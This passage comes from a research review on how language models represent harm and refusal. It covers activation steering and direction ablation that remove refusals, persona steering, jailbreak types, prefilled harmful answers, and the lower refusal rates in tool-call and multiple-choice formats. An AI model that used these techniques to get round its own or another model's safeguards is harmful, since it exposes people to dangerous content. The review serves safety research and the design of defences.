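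### Detecting harm when the model doesn't refuse

A harm signal that remains when refusal fails could be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier, on jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, and on plain requests that the model had wrongly refused or answered.

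Using Qwen2's activations, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. This is one of its most favourable results. Zhao and colleagues describe its overall performance across jailbreak methods as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on harmful ones, so the harmless requests that the model had refused are an important check. Latent Guard did particularly well on these too.

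In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues used simple probes on intermediate activations to detect features correlated with harmful prompts. The probes were up to 99% accurate before the model generated any text, and the features remained even when the model went on to comply. However, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the features it detects.

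Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had minimal impact on the models' internal judgement of harm. (In their forum summary, they write that the fine-tuned model still views such requests as "harmless", evidently a slip for "harmful".) The signal at the end of the request remains after training has removed the refusals, so it is less likely to be merely an early sign of refusal.

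What the fine-tuning did change is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that it also had minimal impact on the refusal signal, although their paper's abstract mentions only harmfulness. If the refusal signal changed little, fine-tuning must have changed how later parts of the model use it. The activations at the end of the template would then no longer track whether the model refuses, and the refusal signal there would be an input to the decision instead of the decision itself.

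### Adversarial text and an older disagreement

Separating harm from refusal also helps reconcile two earlier findings. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of harmful and harmless inputs to identify a representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues report that this representation barely changed when an adversarial suffix followed the request, but that the refusal signal collapsed in their own suffix experiment. Both can be true if the model still recognises the harm but that recognition no longer produces a refusal signal.

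Attention can't use later tokens, so appending a suffix doesn't change any activation on the original request. A stable harm signal is therefore informative only if the researcher measures it within the suffix or after it. Zou and colleagues provide better evidence by amplifying the harmfulness representation. The models then refused harmful requests more often, even with jailbreaks applied, so the harm signal could still drive refusal when it was strong enough.

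Zhao and colleagues compared both signals on the same jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was low overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some prompts but not for all. *HARC* shows how much this depends on the kind of jailbreak. It measured both signals at the end of the prompt for successful jailbreaks of three kinds in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
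| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Request framed as role-play (DAN) | High | Low |
| Request reworded by another model (PAIR) | Low | High |
| Request disguised as a coding task (CodeAttack) | Low | Low |
| Benign request | Low | Low |

The role-play prompts fit the proposed explanation, since the model registers the harm but the refusal signal is suppressed. The coding prompts fit the rival reading better, because the model seems not to register them as harmful. HARC didn't test adversarial suffixes, so it doesn't directly settle the original disagreement.

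The reworded requests are the hardest to explain because the model answers them despite their high refusal signal. Either a high projection on the refusal direction isn't enough for a refusal, or the direction partly measures something else that these prompts share with plain harmful requests. Their low harm signal may mean that the model misjudged them, but rewording can make a request less harmful as well as harder to recognise.

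### Steering towards a compliant persona

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines whether refusal also depends on the character a model adopts. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B system messages that told them either to be forthcoming, for example by answering like an encyclopedia, or to be evasive. They used the difference in mean activations between these two conditions at the last prompt token as a "compliant persona" direction. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests, then tried to restore refusal in several ways.

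| Intervention | Llama: requests refused | Qwen: requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 instead | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona direction added at 20, then removed at 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction added at 20, then removed at 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
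| Persona direction added at 20, then removed at 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona direction added at 20, random direction removed at 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the persona direction at layer 18 had little effect in either model. The researchers conclude that the models still compute a refusal, and that in the late layers the persona direction controls whether they express it.

Removing the persona direction at layer 18 or 20 can't show where it acts, because the first removal comes before the addition and the second undoes it before any later block can respond. The removals at layers 22 and 24 show that most of the effect on refusal still depended on the persona direction at layer 22, but much of it had spread to other parts of the activation by layer 24.

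The refusal direction's failure at layer 14 is also weak evidence that the suppression happens later. The researchers classed 95.8% of Llama's answers in this condition as harmful compliance, almost entirely because Llama Guard 3 flagged them. But a judge that rated harmful detail from 0 to 3 gave the same answers an average of 0.01, so they contained almost nothing harmful. The intervention may have disrupted the answers in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that adding the refusal direction early may introduce a separate failure.

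Adding the persona direction also did not turn every refusal into harmful help. Llama then gave harmful answers to 42.2% of requests, while 56.2% of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers call these answers "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic. But 25.9% of the unmodified Qwen's answers fall into the same category, so the category may also include coherent, harmless replies.

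It is unclear whether the direction represents a persona. The evasive system messages include direct orders to refuse, so the direction partly contrasts being told to answer with being told not to, and it is unsurprising that adding it reduces refusals. The researchers argue that the persona direction doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. However, a long enough vector can still substantially lower the projection on the refusal direction at these angles, and the researchers don't report how much that projection changed.

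The study also computed an "assistant axis", which separates the model's default assistant character from other roles. The persona direction's cosine with this axis was only 0.10 to 0.13, and the refusal direction's was −0.12 to −0.06. The study shows that a direction derived from instructions to comply can override refusal late in the network. It never added or removed the assistant axis itself, so it doesn't test whether refusal depends on the assistant character.

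### What separate steps imply about superficiality

Weng and colleagues' distinction between recognition and refusal writing also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. If they are, someone can change whether a model refuses without changing what it recognises. Fine-tuning and some jailbreaks seem to do this. Refusal is a shallow control in that respect, because the model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

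If an intervention stops a model from refusing but leaves its recognition of harm intact, that doesn't show that refusal is independent of that recognition. The model's refusals may have depended on it before the intervention.

There is good evidence that the harm signal can cause refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and the reply-inversion test makes it unlikely that the direction works only by promoting refusal words. But models also answer some requests with a high harm signal and refuse some with a low one, so other features, such as alarming wording, must also contribute.

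To show that ordinary refusals depend on the harm signal, a researcher would have to remove that signal from the model's activations on harmful requests, leave the refusal direction intact, and count the refusals that remain. Even if nearly all the refusals disappeared, the harm signal could still be a crude cue that uses little of what the model represents about right and wrong.

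## What safety training adds to the base model

Post-training may give a chat model a new, simple mechanism that makes it refuse in response to a crude cue, or the model's refusals may draw on distinctions it learned in pretraining. Comparing chat models with their base models helps to distinguish these possibilities. The refusals, the direction that controls them and the model's representation of harm could each arise at a different stage of training.

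### Refusals by base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs Refuse Too*, 2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests.

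A refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful. The base models' training data may also have included chatbot refusals. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, and their developers may have filtered the pretraining text or added synthetic text to it. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version were long and moralising.

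A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on how strongly the prompt suggests an assistant. In the discussion of *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B, trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests, but refused all of them once a system prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims that it does not understand or cannot help. If a model also refuses harmless requests under the same prompt, its high refusal rate is not evidence that it recognises harm.

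### Moving directions between base and chat models

Kissane and colleagues also extracted a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model. Adding either one made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and many harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction stopped most of the base model's refusals. The researchers conclude that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models. In LLaMA 1, adding either direction made the base model refuse, but ablating them barely changed its refusals. Ablating the chat direction stopped refusals in the chat version, but ablating the base direction didn't.

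Arditi and colleagues likewise found that base models express the chat model's refusal direction similarly, and suggest that safety training repurposes an existing representation. But the refusal direction usually includes a harm component, so a base model that represents harm without connecting it to refusal could give the same result.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base to chat models. The base and chat refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B had a very low cosine, and the base direction had little effect in two of three chat models:

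| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, no intervention | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| With the chat direction ablated | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| With the base direction ablated | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless requests refused, no intervention | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| With the chat direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| With the base direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

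Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. Ablation in Qwen is a clear exception to the poor transfer, although they count it as a failure too.

The prompt format may explain part of the difference. Qwen is the only one of the three models whose base and chat versions received the same template. For Llama, the base direction came from the fourth-to-last token of a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, and the chat direction came from the last token of the official template. Directions taken from different templates and token positions could have a low cosine similarity even if post-training had changed little.

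The same study found that a direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in base and chat models and worked equally well in both. That direction came from the end of the same statement in both models, so format may also partly explain the contrast with refusal.

### When the direction appears

Researchers can use published intermediate checkpoints to find when in training a model acquires a direction whose ablation reduces refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested five checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation stopped some of the refusals. Ablation was much more effective at the three later checkpoints, although the direction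 hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning.

Labunets also proposes a reason why training would produce one shared direction. Suppose the example refusals all begin with the same token $r$. At the last layer, the training step that makes this token more likely moves the activation along

$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the unembedding vector of token $k$ and $p_k$ its current probability. The first term is the same for every harmful request, so requests about fraud and requests about weapons push the activations in much the same direction.

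In the finished chat model, simulated training steps on refusals moved middle-layer activations towards the refusal direction, and steps on compliant answers moved them away from it. This is weak evidence about the direction's origin. The finished model already refuses when its activations move in that direction, so any training step that makes refusal more likely would tend to move them that way. Repeating the simulation on the base model would be a better test.

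### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson asks whether refusal uses what a model learned about right and wrong in pretraining. The main model is OLMo-3 7B, which has 25 available checkpoints from pretraining and post-training.

Reblitz-Richardson located moral content by subtracting the mean activation on morally neutral text from the mean on morally loaded text in each of three datasets, which cover everyday actions, fables and common-sense moral judgements. The three directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the cosine similarity between the moral direction and its final pretrained version was 0.869, and it rose to 0.999 by the last steps of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the direction by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where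 it stayed through later stages of training.

The paper calls this moral comprehension, which may be too strong. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, even at 1,000 steps, when a model has learned little. So much of what these directions capture is probably easy to learn, such as moral vocabulary.

The refusal direction, however, has only a weak precursor in the base model. The same contrast gives a direction in the base model whose cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.155, though this is well above 0.070, the value that 95% of comparable random directions fall below. Noise explains almost none of the difference between the two directions, because each was nearly identical when recomputed from half the prompts. The precursor also did not move closer to the refusal direction late in pretraining. Over 13 checkpoints it settled into a stable form, while its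 cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

Activations also vary unusually little along the finished refusal direction. Its variance ranks at the very bottom compared with random directions matched to the activations' overall spread, while the precursor's is at the 37th percentile. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built a largely new control in a part of the activation space that carries little else.

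The similarity between the base and chat models is 0.155 for the refusal direction and 0.757 for the moral direction. The paper instead contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, which is the moral direction's similarity between two stages of pretraining. The moral direction is also averaged over the text's own tokens, while the refusal direction comes from a template token whose role the model learns mainly in post-training. A moral direction measured at that token might have changed more too.

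Ablation results support the view that control of refusal is separable from moral content. On a mixture of borderline and harmful requests, ablating the refusal direction reduced OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero. The probe for moral content remained perfectly accurate, and accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (73% and 75%). Because the starting rate was only 25%, this result provides little evidence about requests that a model refuses firmly. The evidence is somewhat stronger for another set of harmful requests, where the rate fell from 57.5% to zero.

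A second kind of ablation removed the refusal direction from the activations at layer 16 alone. This raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%, with 33 of 100 requests newly refused and 17 newly answered. Removing a direction for moral judgement at the same layer raised the rate to 74%, while removing five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgement and refusal may therefore be less separate in OLMo-3 than the first ablation suggests.

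### Swapping moral content between matched requests

The angle between the refusal direction and the moral subspace can't show whether refusal uses moral content. Activations at OLMo-3's decision position vary in effectively 15 dimensions, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of ordinary text. With so few dimensions, even a moral direction overlaps with the other moral directions no more than a random direction does, so a small overlap with the refusal direction isn't evidence that refusal lacks moral content.

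Reblitz-Richardson therefore uses an interchange test, a form of activation patching:

1. Take two requests with similar wording but different moral content, such as planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to manage them honestly.
2. Copy the activations from one into the run on the other. Measure how far this shifts the decision position along the refusal direction, and along a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.
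3. Repeat the swap, but copy only the part that lies along the $k$ main directions separating moral from neutral text, with $k$ increasing from 1 to 16.
4. For refusal and for judgement, divide the shift from the partial swap by the shift from the full swap:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift when copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift when copying everything}}$$

If refusal depended on moral content as broadly as judgement does, both ratios should rise together as $k$ increases. The refusal figures below come from 42 pairs:

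| Moral directions copied | Moral judgement | Refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Copying only a single harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal, and copying random directions gave almost nothing. Adding more moral content did not raise refusal much above 0.33, but it continued to affect judgement. Reblitz-Richardson infers that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a perception of harm and do not depend on most of what the model represents about morality.

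The second half of that inference is better supported than the first. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the full effect on refusal, the other two thirds come from something else that differs between the requests, which could be topic, wording or other information about harm.

The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. A related estimate of the gap is 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39), and about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the question, according to the paper. The refusal curve levelled off in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, but the later pairs alone were inconclusive.

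The test also measures shifts along directions, not actual refusals. OLMo-3 produces few refusals to compare those shifts with. In a series of requests with increasingly harmful intent, it refused only about 17% of those at the most severe level.

### Different results in Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss

Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the opposite result. At layer 12, copying moral content produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction produced only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to respond to moral content about as broadly as judgement does.

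Consistent with this, ablation reduced Llama's refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60%. Random directions of the same length left accuracy at about 75%.

The choice of layer explains some of the difference between the models. At layer 12, OLMo-3's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, much closer together than at layer 16. Llama couldn't be compared properly at layer 16 because, by that layer, removing harmful content no longer consistently lowered its refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that refusal is settled at an earlier layer in Llama.

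The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. With 19 pairs, refusal reached 0.54, above the 0.38 for harm alone, but the test couldn't establish whether refusal responds less broadly than judgement.

For gpt-oss-20b, the evidence is only a correlation. Its refusal direction resembles the harm direction more than it resembles other moral content. The model's written reasoning can also change whether it refuses. When the researcher inserted reasoning that described benign requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. When the inserted reasoning described harmful requests as benign, it answered six of ten, and five of ten in a repeat. No single direction reliably controlled refusal in this model, and the best one coherently reversed only 4% of refusals.

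The full interchange test therefore supports a narrow harm signal in one model, while a smaller version of the test suggests a broader signal in Llama. The four models differ in developer, size and training, so the results can't show why refusal responds to a wider range of moral content in some models than in others.

### A linear output layer on a base model

Another way to find out what the base model already has is to leave all its layers unchanged and retrain only the final step that turns activations into words. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this with a base model's unembedding matrix $W_b$. They added a learned change $\Delta W_b$, so that the scores for the next token became

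$$\hat{l} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\,h$$

where $h$ is the base model's final activation. They trained $\Delta W_b$ to match the chat model's next-token probabilities on about 3,000 questions, including 421 harmful ones from AdvBench. The new layer can't combine information from different tokens or detect anything that isn't already in $h$. The researchers call whatever it recovers superficial knowledge.

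They tested it on separate questions. Each cell gives the result for the base model, the base model with the new layer, and the chat model:

| | Answers rated maximally harmful | School mathematics correct | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% / 0% / 0% | 4% / 14% / 23% | 34% / 66% / 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% / 0% / 0% | 7% / 23% / 32% | 23% / 55% / 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% / 12% / 6% | 22% / 28% / 44% | 33% / 64% / 75% |
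| Qwen 3B | 29% / 0% / 0% | 64% / 67% / 72% | 40% / 65% / 74% |

In Llama 2, the layer recovers all of the safety gain, 58% of the mathematics gain, and 78% of the truthfulness gain. The gains it doesn't recover seem to involve reasoning across the text. In one example, the modified base model set out a shopping problem in the chat model's step-by-step style and calculated the three costs correctly, but added them to get $894 instead of $694.

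The safety result means that the base model's final activation already contains enough information to avoid harmful answers to this kind of question. Chen and colleagues also trained a version whose only input was the base model's scores for its highest-ranked next tokens. It removed the harmful answers too, and worked almost as well when they moved it from the 7B model to the 13B model. These scores therefore contain much of the necessary information, which fits the finding that base models sometimes refuse on their own.

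The layer is linear, but for Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million adjustable weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 coordinates). The harmful questions used for training and testing also come from one collection with a fairly uniform style, so the layer could rely on typical wording. The study doesn't test harmless requests that sound alarming, where a rule based on wording would fail.

The result also does not show how the chat model refuses, because a linear output layer can reproduce the effect of a refusal direction in the middle layers through a different mechanism.

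### Reconciling the precursor, the transfers and the new control

The chat model's refusal direction can be largely new and still work in the base model. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction $\hat{g}$ has a cosine of $c = 0.155$ with the base model's precursor $\hat{b}$. Adding a vector of length 20 along $\hat{g}$ would therefore move the base model's activation by $0.155 \times 20 = 3.1$ along $\hat{b}$. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests normally differ by 3 along $\hat{b}$, this is enough to make the base model treat a harmless request like a harmful one.

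Ablation is much less forgiving. If an activation extends a distance $a$ along the precursor, removing the chat direction leaves

$$\hat{b}\cdot\big(a\hat{b} - \hat{g}\,(\hat{g}\cdot a\hat{b})\big) = a\,(1 - c^2)$$

With $c = 0.155$, 97.6% of the precursor's signal remains. Addition can therefore succeed even with a weak precursor, but successful ablation suggests a larger overlap. The exceptions are when later blocks combine the two directions, or when the refusals were so marginal that a small loss stopped them.

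In LLaMA 1, adding directions worked across models but ablating them did not, as one would expect if the base model had only a weak precursor. Qwen 1.5 looks more like a strengthened mechanism, because ablation worked both from base to chat and from chat to base. The results for Gemma 2 9B are mixed. Ablating the chat direction stopped the base model's refusals, but ablating the base direction lowered the chat model's refusal rate only from 98% to 87%. The base model's refusals may have been easier to stop. Post-training probably works differently in different models, and it would have more to strengthen when the pretraining data already contains assistant-style refusals.

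The evidence for continuity between base and chat models is better for the representation of harm than for refusal. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and chat models and found that the chat models write refusal more strongly to the residual stream but show no systematic gain in recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's judgement of harm survives fine-tuning that removes its refusals.

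Post-training might strengthen the base model's precursor to refusal or build a new control. To test which, a researcher could extract the precursor from a base model, using the same template and token position as in the chat model, and ablate it at every later checkpoint. Ablation should keep stopping refusals as they become more frequent if post-training strengthens the precursor, but its effect should weaken if post-training builds a new control. OLMo-3 would be a good candidate because its checkpoints are public.

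A second measurement would show whether the chat model's refusal relies on the base model's ability to recognise harm. The researcher would copy the base model's activations on a harmful request into the chat model, at the request's tokens, and see whether the chat model still refuses. Du and colleagues ran this kind of test with factual statements. The base model's activations almost always worked in the chat model, but the chat model's activations often failed in the base model. The same result for harmful requests would mean that refusal can use a recognition of harm learned in pretraining, even where the direction that triggers refusal is new.

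## Refusal beyond the first words of an answer, and training to extend it

Post-training may build a new control for refusal or strengthen an existing one. Researchers usually measure its effect just before the answer begins, but the best-known evidence that refusal is superficial comes from comparing the chat model with its base model at each token of the answer.

### Where in the answer chat and base models differ

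The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from Qi and colleagues. They took 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. They then compared how a chat model and its base model predict each token of that answer. If $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$, the difference between the predictions at token $k$ is

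$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \big\|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, this Kullback–Leibler divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Post-training therefore changes the later tokens of a harmful answer very little, and an answer that starts by complying tends to keep complying.

A model can become very unlikely to give a harmful answer $h$ even if only the opening changes. The probability of the whole answer is

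$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make this product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. Qi and colleagues argue that the usual methods give little reason to reduce the second. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start by helping. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that the reward would penalise.

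Base models also give far fewer harmful answers when the answer already begins with a refusal phrase. The base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without such an opening, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% with one of five refusal phrases. For the base Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The chat models almost always open with such phrases themselves. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Post-training could therefore achieve most of its safety gain just by making these phrases likely.

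The divergence curve has two weaknesses as evidence. First, two models may agree on later tokens in any text, because later tokens are often easier to predict. For example, fewer words are likely in the middle of a numbered list than at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues note that others have seen similar patterns over the course of an answer in broader work on alignment. Plotting the same curve for harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety. Second, the curve covers only output probabilities, and two models can make nearly the same prediction while their activations differ.

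A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the opening of an answer matters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five answer tokens close to their original values, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

### What remains readable in the middle of an answer

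A model might continue a harmful answer because it no longer represents the content as harmful, or because it still does but that representation doesn't lead to a refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes trained on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and validated on 3,000. They recorded activations every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each answer, both at the last token so far and at an assistant header (the part of the chat template that opens the assistant's turn) inserted after it.

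A linear probe on the header tokens classified conversations as harmful or benign with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Probes on the last answer token did consistently worse. Within the header, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, while an ordinary line break gave a weaker one. On other datasets of harmful requests, the header probe still flagged nearly all the harmful answers 2,500 tokens in, when the models themselves almost never refused.

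The information therefore remains after the model stops refusing. However, safety training probably contributes less to it than probe accuracy suggests, because by then the model has hundreds of tokens of harmful text in its context. In a test with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, two separate safety classifiers flagged 91% to 99.6% of cases, so harm is easy to detect in such text. Probing base models would help show what safety training adds.

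The header tokens may give a clearer signal because they are the same in every conversation. An activation on an answer token also represents the current word and helps predict the next one, and both words vary widely.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models continue from the inserted header. Most of the well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful answer. The header returns the model to the start of a turn, where it learned to refuse, and makes the harmful text part of what it responds to. Refusal in these models is shallow in that it depends on position, but it is still connected to recognition of harm. However, a DeepSeek reasoning model refused less often after the header, although the probe on its activations was still close to 100% accurate, so a readable signal isn't always enough to produce refusal.

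*HARC* reports a harm signal in the answer's own tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was low at the end of requests that another model had reworded, but high while Llama wrote the harmful answers. For requests disguised as coding tasks, it rose only moderately. The researchers took each reading at the token where that kind of answer had its strongest signal, which may explain why they found a signal where Zhang and colleagues' probes on the most recent token did poorly. Choosing the strongest token also makes a high reading more likely. The direction used to measure the signal comes from comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so it may mostly describe the text already written.

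### Reasoning models

Weng and colleagues found that in reasoning models, the MLPs strongly promote refusal words only when the visible answer begins. This finding doesn't show what the written reasoning contributes.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the written reasoning from the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model normally refuses. They computed difference-in-means directions at the last template token after the request and at the end of the reasoning, and pushed the activations away from refusal at one layer. In each condition, they changed what happened to the reasoning:

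| Written reasoning | Activations pushed away from refusal | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, kept fixed | Yes, with the direction from the end of the request | 39% |
| Original text, kept fixed | Yes, with the direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| None | Yes, with the direction from the end of the request | 70% |
| Written anew during the intervention | Yes, with the direction from the end of the request | 94% |
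| Text from the 94% condition, reused | No | 48% |

The same direction reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 94% when the model could write new reasoning. The new reasoning alone, with normal activations, reversed 48%. Even with only 100 requests, the main differences are much too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning and the activations carry refusal jointly.

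This is probably because intervening on the activations doesn't delete words already in the reasoning. If those words include a statement that the request would hurt people and that the model should decline, later tokens can still attend to it. In the examples the researchers inspected, the original reasoning emphasized ethical objections that the new reasoning left out. They didn't test whether removing those passages alone would change the outcome.

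The 70% figure is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it to mean that the original reasoning weakens the intervention's effect, but they don't report how often the model refuses with no reasoning and no intervention. If it already answers some requests in that condition, part of the rise from 39% to 70% has nothing to do with the direction. Results also varied between layers, and the figures seem to be the best for each condition.

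This model's refusals were also hard to count. Phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals in 50 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, so they used a Llama Guard classifier, which correctly classified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other responses.

The study covers one model, but it agrees with the earlier result that inserted reasoning could change whether gpt-oss-20b refused. In such models, refusal involves far more than the first few output tokens. Asking how many directions control it is also less meaningful, because the reasoning text partly controls it.

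### Single-letter replies and tool calls

Epifantsev and colleagues tested refusal in a reply format that leaves no room for a refusal in words. They compared open questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions that required a single letter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, including those of questions that Llama refused in most of its open answers.

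In Llama, the internal signal nearly disappeared too. At layer 11, activations on the open questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the single-letter versions, the similarity was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. In Qwen, it was near zero for both formats, so the evidence there was weak.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that pushed hardest towards the answer letters, the probability of a refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%, whereas disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is evidence of some competition, but most of the refusals didn't return. The heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can't explain why the signal is already weak at layer 11. The model may treat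 an exam question as less harmful, or it may recognise the harm but not pass that information on. The study didn't measure a harmfulness direction, which would help separate these explanations.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared conversation with tool calls, in which a model acts through software instead of replying in words. All eight models they tested refused fewer harmful requests when told to use a tool. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Depending on the model and the instructions, between 23% and 88% of the drop appeared when the tools were visible but the model was told to reply in prose.

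A harmfulness direction extracted from conversations still separated harmful from benign tool requests, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But models were less likely to refuse a request with the same projection on this direction in the tool format than in conversation. The researchers describe this as a higher refusal threshold.

The higher threshold for tool calls may be partly an artefact. The tool format shifts activations no more along the harmfulness direction than along random ones, so equal projections in the two formats may not mean equal recognition of harm. But a uniform shift wouldn't explain why the curves have different shapes. In conversation, the models refused most requests at almost any level of the harm signal, while in tool calls refusals rose steeply once the signal was high enough. The models' refusal of tool calls therefore still depends on recognised harm, but requires a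 stronger signal.

### Training models to turn back

These results suggest that developers could make refusal less superficial by extending it to more of the answer, spreading it over more directions, or linking it more strongly to the model's recognition of harm.

To extend refusal beyond the first words of an answer, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. The refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text otherwise. To preserve the model's helpfulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers.

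This training made the model diverge much more from the base model at later tokens. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. Adversarial suffixes on requests from AdvBench succeeded 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6%. General quality fell slightly, with the model's answers beating those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

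The effect weakens deeper into the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had this kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused 47% to 61% of the time across four collections of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary model. That is a large improvement, but the model seems to have learned partly to switch to refusing near the start of an answer, rather than whenever it is producing harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the recovery training, although it sometimes removed refusal less completely than in the original model.

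The recovery experiments concern only how many output tokens refusal affects. They don't test whether the retrained model uses more directions, uses more of the network, or relies more on recognised harm.

### Making later unsafe tokens less likely

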